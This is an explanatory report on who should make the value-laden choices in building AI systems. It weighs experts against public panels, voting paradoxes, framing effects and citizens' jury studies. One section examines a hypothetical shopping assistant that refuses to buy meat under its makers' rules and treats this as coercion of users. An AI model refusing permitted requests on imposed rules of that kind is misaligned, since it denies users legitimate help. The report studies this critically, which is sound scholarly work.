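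Johnson goes further about means, arguing that even a preference for simple theories can carry social values. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien at the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not allowed for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and researchers took about twenty years to find that women were receiving nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. In Johnson's account, the researchers favoured a simple picture in which the male body was the standard case.

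A defender of the technocratic objection could call this an ordinary mistake about metabolism. Hardly anyone who knew the facts would have defended the dose, and more research corrected it. But before anyone knew the facts, someone had to decide whether checking the dose separately in women was worth the money. How much to worry about an unknown harm to one group is partly a question of values, and researchers who take men as the standard are unlikely to ask it.

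### Who writes the list of options?

An expert who doesn't make the final choice may still decide which options people can choose from. Bachmann and colleagues suggest letting people vote only on architectures that are powerful enough for the task. Suppose one model finds 90% of the patients who will need emergency care, and another finds 86% but is much easier for doctors to interpret. An engineer who sets the minimum at 88% has excluded the second model before the panel meets. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest using people's preferences to rule out unacceptable designs and leaving developers to choose among the rest. This gives the engineer less influence, though the panel can only veto designs it knows about.

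Even with a complete list of options, the order of voting can matter. Suppose patients, doctors and managers have equal numbers of votes and rank three possible labels for the hospital's software as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Chronic conditions | Emergency visits | Avoidable cost |
| Doctors | Emergency visits | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions |
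| Managers | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions | Emergency visits |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer chronic conditions to emergency visits, two-thirds prefer emergency visits to avoidable cost, and two-thirds prefer avoidable cost to chronic conditions. If the chair holds a vote on two of these labels and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore decide the result without casting a vote, by choosing which label to hold back. This pattern of disagreement is unusual, and many groups will have a clear favourite.

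Wording can also change people's choices. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 44% chose radiation when the results were presented as the chance of dying, but only 18% did when the same results were presented as the chance of surviving. Doctors were about as easily swayed as patients, so handing the choice to experts would not have removed the effect.

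The designers of a consultation make similar decisions when they summarise the responses. For *The urban right to AI*, community organisations in Montréal supplied 634 concepts about inclusive public spaces, which became six criteria for comparing images. An image-generating model was then trained further on people's comparisons. Residents at a workshop compared the new model with the original. Of their 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the new model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A city official could truthfully report either that 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference favoured the new model, or that only a third of all judgments favoured it. *The urban right to AI* gives all the figures and treats the neutral answers as a sign that the city should look further.

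A panel can partly protect itself by asking for options missing from the list, hearing from experts who disagree, and seeing the same figures in more than one form. But it would need help from people who know what else is technically possible, preferably people who don't work for the developer.

### Is it enough to disclose value judgments?

If experts can't avoid value judgments, they could at least declare them. The designers of the hospital's software could write down why they chose the label, how bad they considered each kind of error, and which alternatives they rejected. If the hospital disagreed with those judgments, it could then turn down the software or ask for a different version.

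Disclosure of this kind works best for decisions that designers know they are making. A company that uses sales figures to identify good employees can easily explain why, and readers will notice that the figures leave out teamwork. Disclosure works less well when designers don't notice a value judgment, as often happened in the data science team that Passi studied. Some problems also come from what a model learns, so the designers' reasons don't reveal them. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that photographs of malignant ones were more likely to include a ruler. Its designers could have described their aims honestly without mentioning rulers, because they didn't know the system had learned this.

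Developers therefore also have to test and report how a system affects different people. A statement of motives from the makers of the software that predicted health-care costs would have shown that they cared about spending, but it wouldn't have revealed the racial gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Tools that explain individual scores wouldn't have been enough either, because they can show which facts raised a patient's score but not whether the score predicts the right thing.

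Full disclosure still leaves the decision with whoever made it. A patient can read and understand that the only hospital nearby puts savings before need, and still be unable to do anything about it. A disclosure can also mislead, because a company that promises "fair" software may mean equal error rates while readers take it to mean equal treatment for equally ill people.

### Which decisions are technical?

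To help divide the work, we can ask whether people who agreed on every relevant fact would still disagree about what to do. The table applies this question to the eight stages of development that Bachmann and colleagues describe. The question and the sorting are this report's own, and other people might well sort some stages differently.

| Decision | Where people would still disagree | Where they would mostly agree |
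|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the system | Whether software should rank patients at all | Whether the records can support a prediction |
| What data to collect and keep | How much privacy to give up, and whom the data should represent | Whether to repair a corrupted file |
| How to label the data | What counts as abusive | Whether a scan shows a broken bone |
| Which architecture to use | How much energy or clarity to trade for accuracy | Most details of the internal design |
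| What objective and yardstick to use | Whether to predict cost or illness | Whether the formula matches the chosen aim |
| How to refine the model's behaviour | Which values a chatbot should follow | Which training method instils them most reliably |
| Whether the system is ready for release | How many errors are tolerable | Whether the tests measured the errors correctly |
| How to adjust the system in use | Which news sources a chatbot should draw on | How to retrieve a document quickly |

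Every stage has something in both columns, so the compromise is unworkable if it means handing whole stages to the public or to experts. Dividing each stage works better, but it requires someone who can recognise a value question in the middle of technical work. The right-hand column covers most of the daily work on architecture and data repair, while the left-hand column covers much of what matters in setting objectives and deciding whether to release a system.

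People never agree on every fact, so answering the question takes a guess. The answer also depends on who you imagine disagreeing. In a 1961 survey by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Doctors who consulted only each other could have taken this for settled medical practice. By the late 1970s, a similar survey found that nearly all doctors preferred to tell the patient. To use the question well, a developer has to consider the people a system affects as well as colleagues with the same training.

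### Must everything go to a vote?

Even if almost every stage involves values, the public doesn't have to vote on thousands of decisions. A vote may not be the right way to settle a value-laden decision, or the decision may not be important enough to justify one. People could disagree endlessly about the colour of a warning message on the hospital's screens, but a designer can choose the colour.

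Many questions can be put to the public in a more general form. Bachmann and colleagues expect people to have views on the overall make-up of a dataset, not on individual items in it. They also say that a complex collective procedure usually can't run while a system is answering questions, so people have to agree on principles beforehand. Organisations with technical staff, such as patients' groups or regulators, could represent the public on more specialised questions. Where a choice hardly affects anyone else, such as how formally a chatbot writes, each user can make it.

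Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical limits with methods that use the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose five people say the hospital's software may miss at most 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 40% of seriously ill patients. The median is 5%, and it stays there if the last person exaggerates and says 90%, whereas the average rises from 11.4% to 21.4%. The panel can set a limit this way without discussing engineering, and the engineers can then look for the cheapest way to meet it.

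The hospital would still need a way to catch value judgments that turn up during technical work. It could tell its engineers to make routine choices themselves but report any choice that would give more than, say, one place in twenty to a different patient. This would be fairly easy for the hospital, since its engineers can train a small model several times and compare the lists of patients. Developers of large language models could seldom afford to repeat a full training run, so they would have to compare smaller models and hope the differences carry over to the full-size model. Someone outside the team would also need to check which choices the engineers had compared, because engineers can't report the effect of an alternative they never tried.

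## If a choice involves values, should the public make it?

Suppose the reply from values is right about the hospital's software, and facts alone do not settle the choice of label. Engineers then have no special claim to choose it, but that doesn't give the public a claim either. A judge who sentences a burglar has to weigh punishment against mercy, and hardly anyone would rather hold a vote. Parents choosing a school may weigh discipline against freedom without consulting their neighbours. Written out, the argument has a hole in it:

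1. The choice of label is value-laden.
2. Technical knowledge does not settle value-laden choices.
3. So engineers' knowledge does not entitle them to choose the label.
4. (Missing premise)
5. So the public should choose the label, or appoint the people who do.

Ovadya and colleagues briefly answer the technocratic critique, but their answer reaches only about the third line of the argument. They add that citizens' assemblies can decide well, but that ability doesn't give assemblies the right to decide.

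Steingrüber and Baum explain why democrats need a further premise. If someone could prove that the sickest patients should come first, the proof would justify the hospital's rule, whoever wrote it. Nobody can, because reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much. They also disagree about whether such questions have right answers and how anyone would find them. An AI system also has to respect law and manners, which creates more disagreement. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, and people disagree about whether the law or politeness can ever outweigh a moral reason. Since no theory can justify the rules, democrats hope to justify them through a fair procedure.

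### Does knowing better make someone the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund replies to people who claim power because they know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian on a train may know what the passenger beside her should eat, but she has no right to take away his sandwich. Likewise, an ethicist could be correct about which patients should come first and still have no right to make that decision for them.

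Estlund holds that power over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept. An appeal to moral expertise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. Giving everyone one vote avoids ranking people in this way. Estlund also requires that a democratic procedure tend to do better than chance, because if equal treatment were enough, a coin toss would do.

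The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that this kind of argument would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible form of government. Someone who thinks most voters are badly informed has a reason to object to obeying them. If one such objection is enough, nobody may govern. If it isn't, democrats need a definition of a "reasonable" objection that doesn't assume their conclusion, and Mulligan thinks the existing definition is inadequate.

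Majorities also have trouble answering Estlund's question. Suppose a panel of 50 patients votes 26 to 24 to put the sickest first. The 24 must live with a rule they opposed, just as they would if an ethicist had written it. Estlund calls showing that democracy as such can avoid this a "Holy Grail", and thinks no one has found it yet. He extends this doubt to theories that base democracy on a right to equal power or a right against social hierarchy. Losing a vote still has an advantage over taking orders, because the losers counted for as much as the winners and may win next time. That advantage is much smaller for people who lose every time.

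Critics of epistocracy also raise the demographic objection. People who know a lot about politics tend to differ from everyone else in other ways, such as income, and these differences could distort their decisions. A committee of ethicists might know all the arguments about fair treatment without any member ever having struggled to pay for a taxi to a clinic. Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that it relies on doubtful empirical claims when used against the others. Gibbons argues in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* that the same reasoning would count against democracy. A panel that meets on weekday mornings, for example, will attract few people with inflexible jobs. The objection is a good reason to check who sits on any deciding body, but it doesn't show that the body should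 consist of lay people.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, offer a premise that doesn't depend on who knows more. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that some people dominate others when they can set the conditions of the others' actions and the others have no such power over them. Search engines and social media feeds influence what millions of people see and do, and users have little control over the companies that run them. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that the people affected need a share of control, even if this doesn't improve the results.

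Their conclusion still allows an elected government to make such choices. They accept that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens, though the system could still oppress groups whose views the government had ignored. A health minister could therefore choose the hospital's label, provided she had listened to the patients and given their views proper weight.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues on an algorithm for dividing goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it fairer. They did think it fairer when their groups could discuss the division and change it, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. This suggests that people care about having a say even when it doesn't change the result, but perhaps the discussion just convinced them that the division was already good. The experiment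 also measured what people believed about fairness, and Stone and Mittelstadt warn that such beliefs can be mistaken, particularly about systems that have become part of daily life, which people are reluctant to question. A company could use the same kind of discussion to win acceptance for power that it should not have.

### Is there something a people must do for itself?

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, considers rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human or group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by experts, do not apply to such an AI. His own objection, which applies however good the AI's decisions are, is that under any epistocracy a people as a body lacks adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could still do admirable things in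 their own lives.

British campaigners spent about twenty years on petitions, pamphlets and sugar boycotts before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If an infallible machine had issued the ban in 1787, the British people would have had less to be proud of. But it would have been monstrous to let the trade continue for another twenty years so that they could earn the credit. If collective achievement has value, it must sometimes give way when mistakes seriously harm other people.

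Donahue's argument is also about a people's whole record, so it can't show that the public should make each choice. Few people would count one hospital's choice of label among their country's moral achievements, though they might count a decision about whether software should ration medical care at all. The argument is a reason for a people to make some important decisions itself, but a people could accept it and still leave many of the rest to others.

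### Would the public choose better?

Democrats could fill the gap more simply by showing that public decisions turn out better. One version of this argument is that people know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether this means people are typically better off when they have a say, or only in a particular case. The claim about a particular case is easier to prove, but it can't support a general rule. Democrats must also compare their procedure with expert rule at its best. They can point out that ethicists may have prejudices, but then they have to estimate that risk and show that a public procedure avoids it.

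A patient may know that a nurse's visit at 9 a.m. is useless to her because she will be at work, but she probably doesn't know her own chance of an emergency. Her vote on the label would also affect patients whose lives she knows nothing about. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* suggests replacing the principle that everyone is the best judge of their own interests with a "necessary interlocutor" principle, under which people should take part in discussions about their interests. The new principle is much easier to defend, because the patient can tell the hospital something useful about visits even if she misjudges her risk. But people can take part in a discussion without voting on the outcome, so the principle by itself supports consulting the public more clearly than giving it the final decision.

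Condorcet's jury theorem supports a more ambitious claim, though the benefit depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose three people each have a probability p of finding the right answer, independently of one another. A majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its chance of being right is

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p at 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so three people are right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one person and about 98% for 101 people. If p is 0.5, a group of any odd size is right half the time. If p is below 0.5, larger groups do worse than one person. With p at 0.4, for example, three people are right only 35.2% of the time.

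A majority vote gains less accuracy from a large group when everyone relies on the same briefing. Suppose all 101 people read one that is sound four times out of five, in which case each reader has a 65% chance of being right. When it is misleading, each has a 40% chance. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong when the briefing is misleading. Adding more people would not help, though a second briefing from someone who disagrees with the first might.

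Steingrüber and Baum note that supporters of epistocracy can also apply the theorem to a vote among experts only. If each of eleven ethicists is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the 101 lay people in the original example. A larger public could do better than the ethicists if its members really were independent, but ethicists who all trained in the same tradition aren't fully independent either.

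The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. The question of whether a label overlooks many seriously ill patients has one, but it is less clear that the question of whether the sickest should come first does. If 60 out of 100 patients vote for the sickest because that is what they want, the result shows their preference and isn't evidence that they are right. Steingrüber and Baum point out that assuming a right answer fits badly with the doubts about moral truth that made democratic procedures attractive in the first place. A democrat can believe that moral questions have right answers and be unsure who knows them, in which case the theorem could still apply. But someone who relies on the theorem can't also argue that the public should decide because there may be no right answer.

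### The assistant that won't buy meat

Steingrüber and Baum think coercion gives democrats a more promising argument than authority does. Authority is the ability to create real reasons for others to act, as a teacher may do for pupils, while coercive power is the ability to restrict what others are free to do, as a police officer may. AI systems more often raise the question of coercion. For example, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passengers without ordering them to do anything.

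Their main example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because buying meat breaks its rules. To use such cases as an argument for democratic control, democrats must prove four claims:

1. The rules of an AI system can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Rule by moral experts cannot prevent illegitimate coercion.

If a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces anyone, the people who set its rules are responsible. They use the software as a tool, just as someone can use a bank account to control a partner. But a shopper who can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher is still free to buy meat, so the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. The refusal could be coercive if the assistant became the standard way to shop and was very hard to avoid.

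Rival AI systems could therefore remove the coercion without a vote. This strengthens what Ovadya and colleagues call the libertarian critique, which asks whether people should choose for themselves how they use AI. Letting people choose between shopping assistants seems better than a vote, since vegetarians and meat-eaters can both have what they want. Choice works less well if all the products have similar values, as the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly did, at least in English. It also doesn't protect other people. Someone who wants to poison a neighbour will pick the assistant that helps, and the neighbour has no say. Nor can a hospital patient pick a rival ranking tool, because a tool can only allocate scarce places if everyone is on the same list.

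To show that coercion would be unjustified, democrats argue that it is normally wrong and that nobody is certain enough about the contested values to justify an exception. Steingrüber and Baum notice a tension, because people this unsure about morality need to explain why they are sure that coercion is wrong. They suggest people may be more certain of some moral claims than others. This seems right, since someone can be confident that bullying shoppers is wrong and still have no settled view about the ethics of meat.

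The assistant's designers might also justify their choice by "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend for people who are unsure which moral view is correct. Under this rule, they would score each option under each view, weight the scores by their confidence in the views, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a designer is 30% confident that buying meat is wrong. She scores buying it at −10 if it is wrong and 0 if it isn't, and scores refusing at 0 if buying it is wrong and −2 if it isn't. Buying then gets 0.3 × (−10) = −3, while refusing gets 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4, so the assistant should refuse. If she were only 10% confident, the scores would be −1 and −1.8, and the assistant should buy the meat.

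Steingrüber and Baum say that democrats must either criticise the theory behind this rule or argue that it gives the wrong kind of justification. The second reply is more promising. The calculation may show what the designer should do given her own confidence and scores, but it doesn't justify imposing the result on a shopper whose confidence and scores differ.

Democratic procedures have a similar problem. Before people can vote, someone has to decide who may take part and how to count their votes, and these decisions rest on values such as equality that some affected people may reject. If a vote has to justify the voting rules, that vote needs its own rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. The problem is real, but people who disagree about meat often accept the same elections, so they may find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a rule about meat.

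Even if people accept the procedure, they may agree on too little. Nearly everyone might want an assistant not to steal or lie about prices, but this doesn't settle whether it should buy meat. If its makers add rules that some people reject, they again risk coercing those people.

Supporters of expert rule can also ensure that people have a choice of differently aligned assistants, or try to justify their rules by expected choiceworthiness. Steingrüber and Baum therefore conclude that neither a purely democratic nor a purely epistocratic approach may be enough. For at least some uses, they favour combining expert judgment with targeted public input, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems whose values are too uniform. For example, the public could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add any it missed or veto some. In the hospital, patients might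 mention travel time and an ethicist might add the effect on disabled people. Somebody would still have to decide how much each consideration counts, and Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to divide this work.

### Better administration instead of more participation

Himmelreich doubts that any of this calls for involving more people in more decisions about AI. In outline, his five objections are:

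1. The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer to a real demand for legitimacy.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing ways of governing.
3. It uses a lot of resources, and this leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, and creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that motivate it.

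Himmelreich still wants to make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic, so he is not a technocrat. He says that the question is less whether to democratise AI than how. In the hospital's case, this could mean that a health department publishes its reasons for approving a label and answers for them to elected politicians, without a panel of patients. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, notes that Himmelreich's criticism addresses only direct and broad participation, which is one way of democratising the governance of AI. She also warns of "democracy washing", in which a vague promise to democratise AI discourages people from examining what a company is doing.

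Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy because institutions use it within powers they already have. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation of power needs its own justification, even if it adds no coercion. The relation can be new because someone new holds the power or because the power itself has changed. When courts adopted COMPAS risk scores, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, gained influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. Judges' power changed too, since they could now rely on calculations that were hard to examine.

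The reply is convincing about COMPAS, because a law that authorises judges doesn't obviously authorise a company's statisticians. But it shows only that someone must authorise the new power. Stone and Mittelstadt think this authority may come from consent for some systems, from democratic authorisation for others, and for the rest from "public reason", which means justifying power on grounds everyone can reasonably accept. They also accept that insurers, lenders and employers may already have the authority they need under existing law. Himmelreich could agree with all this and ask the legislature to decide whether courts may buy such software and on what terms.

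Wielinga and Buijsman answer the charge of redundancy by pointing out that laws leave some choices open. If a law required AI-generated text to carry a watermark, that would not mean voters had decided that companies may replace translators with AI. But every law leaves something open, sometimes because legislators want employers or individuals to decide it. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore need their further condition, that the open choice gives someone a dominating influence over other people.

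Another reply, in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023), is that people who call for outside democratic control underestimate how much AI influences democratic processes. If voters learn about a proposed law from feeds that a company's software arranges, the company can affect the institution that is supposed to control it. This is a good reason to protect elections and public debate, and the same problem would arise just as much with a citizens' panel whose members read the same feeds.

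Himmelreich doubts that participation cures injustice, and the example of the software that predicted health-care costs gives this doubt some support, since patients could hardly have noticed the software's racial gap themselves. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help with such problems, but they admit there may be better ways. Patients might help most after researchers find a gap, by saying which remedy they could accept.

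### Prejudiced majorities

Popular control can cause injustice. In 1959 two-thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, refused women the vote in national elections. Swiss men accepted the change in 1971, but men in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal votes until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990. A panel choosing the hospital's label could be similarly prejudiced. For example, it could leave out illnesses linked to drug use because most of its members think addicts deserve less help.

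In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley calls this danger "homogenizing democracy", in which people look for the majority's true values, organise all of society around them and push minorities to go along. Democracies have other ways of living with disagreement, such as rules that stop Christians from forcing everyone else to attend church.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, criticise a project that used the name "Democratic AI" for a system trained to design economic rules that a majority would prefer. They argue that democracy involves more than majority voting or finding the most popular policy. On this view, democracy includes protecting minorities. The hospital could forbid its panel to exclude an illness out of contempt for the people who have it, as it would forbid a manager, and a court could enforce the ban. The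 hospital could also follow Young's advice and guarantee seats to groups that others tend to ignore.

These protections limit what the public may decide, and the people who write and interpret them are often judges, who are experts of a kind. But experts can share the prejudices of their time, so giving them the whole decision would not remove the danger. A panel of ethicists would need the same protections against a prejudiced majority as a panel of patients.

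### Who does the explaining?

Guaranteed seats can put an extra burden on the people they are meant to help. Himmelreich says that the most marginalised people often lack the time, money and connections to participate. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a related problem called epistemic exploitation, in which one group systematically benefits from another's knowledge and effort and gives little in return. Universities do this if they routinely expect Black staff to explain diversity problems on top of their normal work. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus compares such demands to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps.

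People can do all this explaining and still have no effect. An institution may ask people of colour about small everyday slights, then demand proof that each one was not a misunderstanding, which is almost impossible to give. A developer could also use a panel's advice to sell a product more easily, without letting the panel ask whether the product should exist.

Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants, recording what they say so that others can check whether it had any effect, and letting them choose which issues to discuss. They also suggest involving people more in governance than in design, because governance gives them control while design demands more of their effort. For the hospital, this would mean asking patients to approve or reject a label rather than spend months helping to build one. Paying people seems the least a hospital should do, and it may allow patients to attend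 who couldn't otherwise afford to. But patients may still feel pressure to take part, because they fear that the software will harm people like them if they stay away, or that saying no to the hospital will affect their care.

Some people are too ill to work, so they couldn't take part even if they were paid. Wielinga and Buijsman say decision-makers should find other ways to learn what these people need, such as informal conversations, and should not ask for participation that can't be effective. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, prefer indirect democratic oversight partly because wide participation could be costly and burdensome. They also think AI systems could make it easier for people to contest decisions about themselves. The hospital could let a patient who missed out on a place challenge the decision through its chatbot. This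 would take her much less effort than joining a panel, but someone with the power to change the decision would still need to read her complaint.

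## Can non-experts decide these questions well?

A panel of patients could understand the hospital's choice of label and still choose badly, or choose well and have the hospital ignore its answer. Most studies of lay participation measure only one or two of understanding, decision quality and influence. Many also measure how much participants valued the event, which helps an organiser decide whether to hold another one but doesn't show that the participants decided well.

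### Understanding a fairness rule

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether American adults could follow definitions of fairness that computer scientists use. The researchers surveyed 147 people online in 2019 and another 349 in early 2020. Each participant read a rule for a decision such as hiring and answered nine questions about what it allowed. Under the simplest rule, demographic parity, women's share of the job offers must equal their share of the applicants. If 200 men and 100 women apply for 30 jobs, 20 offers go to men and 10 to women. Under a harder rule, an employer who turns down 40% of the qualified men must also turn down 40% of the qualified women.

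In the first survey, which used only demographic parity, people answered 6.2 of the nine questions correctly on average. In the second, which added the harder rules, the average score was 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that did not measure understanding consistently. Seven of the nine original questions had only two answers, so guessing would get nearly half of the nine right. The second result therefore suggests that many people understood little of the rule they had read. Graduates scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. Scores were 11 points lower for the rule about qualified people who get no offer than for demographic parity.

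People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the second survey, those who felt confident that they could apply the rule scored no better than those who didn't, so a hospital couldn't tell whether its panel was ready to vote just by asking the members.

People who understood a rule less tended to object to it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second survey found the same pattern, but it was very weak. If the pattern is real, when a company reports wide public support for its definition of fairness, some of that support may be due to people misunderstanding the definition.

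These participants spent about 15 minutes alone with a written explanation and had nobody to ask. Saha and colleagues accept that clearer explanations are possible. The surveys are a good reason not to put a question like the hospital's to an ordinary opinion poll, but they are much weaker evidence about a panel whose members have several days to learn and can question experts. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies to decide how organisations may use people's data, reports that earlier research found high-quality deliberation in such panels. That research also found that the panels can overcome polarisation and that elites cannot easily manipulate them by how they frame an issue. Most of this evidence comes from panels on subjects other than AI.

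People who did not attend a panel may also learn from it. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil study 13 experiments with Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which a small group examines a ballot proposal and writes a short statement for other voters. They note that such statements can improve what the wider electorate knows about a policy. To do the same, the hospital's panel would publish its reasons in a page or two that any patient can read.

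### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, which gave lay people much more time. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, had 18 people each and met for five days in February 2019. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, and to reflect the spread of public opinion about automation. Each juror received £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for one side, and three independent overseers checked the materials for bias.

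The jurors had to choose between three systems. System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted in four settings.

| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
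| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting employees | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave sensible reasons for treating the settings differently. One said of the kidney system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they doubted there was always a single best candidate, and thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. Some thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. One juror, who had no special training, noticed that records of past transplants leave out people who were too ill to receive a kidney, so a system trained on them could widen health inequalities. The gaps in the hospital's records raise much the same problem.

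The two juries reached similar results except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B. Because two groups can hear the same evidence and decide differently, one panel's vote may not reflect the considered opinion of the whole country.

Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses differed too. In the medical settings, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a worker who supports stroke survivors. In the other settings, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. This may explain some of the difference in the votes, but other studies had similar results. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that people in the UK support AI in health care and oppose it in criminal justice. In another study, *Public attitudes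 value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pass a comprehension test and then used a slider to choose between interpretability and accuracy. They valued both but put accuracy first.

The juries come closest to what the reply from values requires, because experts supplied the facts and lay people weighed them. They also show how much the experts had to do beforehand. The organisers invented the accuracy figures to make the choices clear, and assumed that a more accurate system must be harder to explain. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes just as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off. If a panel trusted a developer's mistaken claim that accuracy and explainability conflict, it could give up explanations without gaining any accuracy.

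### A ten-year argument about kidneys

In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how people outside the technical team helped to change a formula that hospitals now use. The formula ranks patients nationally for kidney transplants, because the United States has far fewer donor kidneys than patients who need one. In the early 2000s, a committee of the organisation that runs the transplant system set out to replace an earlier formula that relied heavily on waiting time.

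An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a kidney transplant would give them. Surgeons and statisticians could estimate this from past records. But older patients would have received fewer kidneys, and many people objected at public meetings and in written comments. A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to patients close in age to the donor, and federal officials warned that this could be unlawful age discrimination.

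The compromise rule that took effect in 2014 gives the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant, and allocates the rest mainly by waiting time. It also counts waiting time from the day a patient starts dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later. That helped Black patients in particular, because they had often joined the list late.

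Whether this was a better decision depends on what the formula is for. Simulations suggested that the compromise would produce fewer extra years of life than the early proposal, so anyone who wanted to maximise life years would call it worse. But the people who objected to that proposal understood the estimates and thought that a 60-year-old who had waited for years had a claim that the estimates left out.

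The case is unusually close to the hospital's problem, since the participants argued about what should count in a formula and by how much. But it isn't good evidence about how a random group of citizens would do. Many of the people who spoke up were patients, doctors or donors' relatives who already knew a lot about kidney disease, and specialists ran simulations to show them what each version of the formula would do. The process also took about ten years, which few AI developers would accept. A developer could shorten it by running the simulations before the first meeting.

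### Why do people leave more favourable to AI?

Participants in several recent exercises came to view AI more favourably. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll in Norway, in which people answered a survey, learned about and discussed the issue, then answered the survey again. The researchers compared participants with a control group and found that support for AI in public services rose as people learned more. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), shows that people still supported AI less for parole than for the other two uses they discussed. The English jurors were also wary of AI in criminal justice.

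In November 2025, 40 people met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. They too left with a more favourable view of AI on average, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The report gives high scores for respect and neutrality, but describes no control group or test of what members had learned. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for all four days. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to place themselves on the political right. A weighted lottery partly corrected this, so that 37.5% of members had degrees, compared with 49% of volunteers.

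EPFL's AI centre ran the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to the subject. The members' 20 proposals included lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the suggested recipients. This doesn't prove that anyone steered the members, since 57% of the people surveyed before the assembly already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But there would be no such doubt if the organiser had had nothing to gain from the proposals.

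The other proposals included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They show that the members could agree on priorities in four days, but not whether they could have settled a harder question, such as how many mistakes a system should be allowed to make before the proposed audit body refuses it a label.

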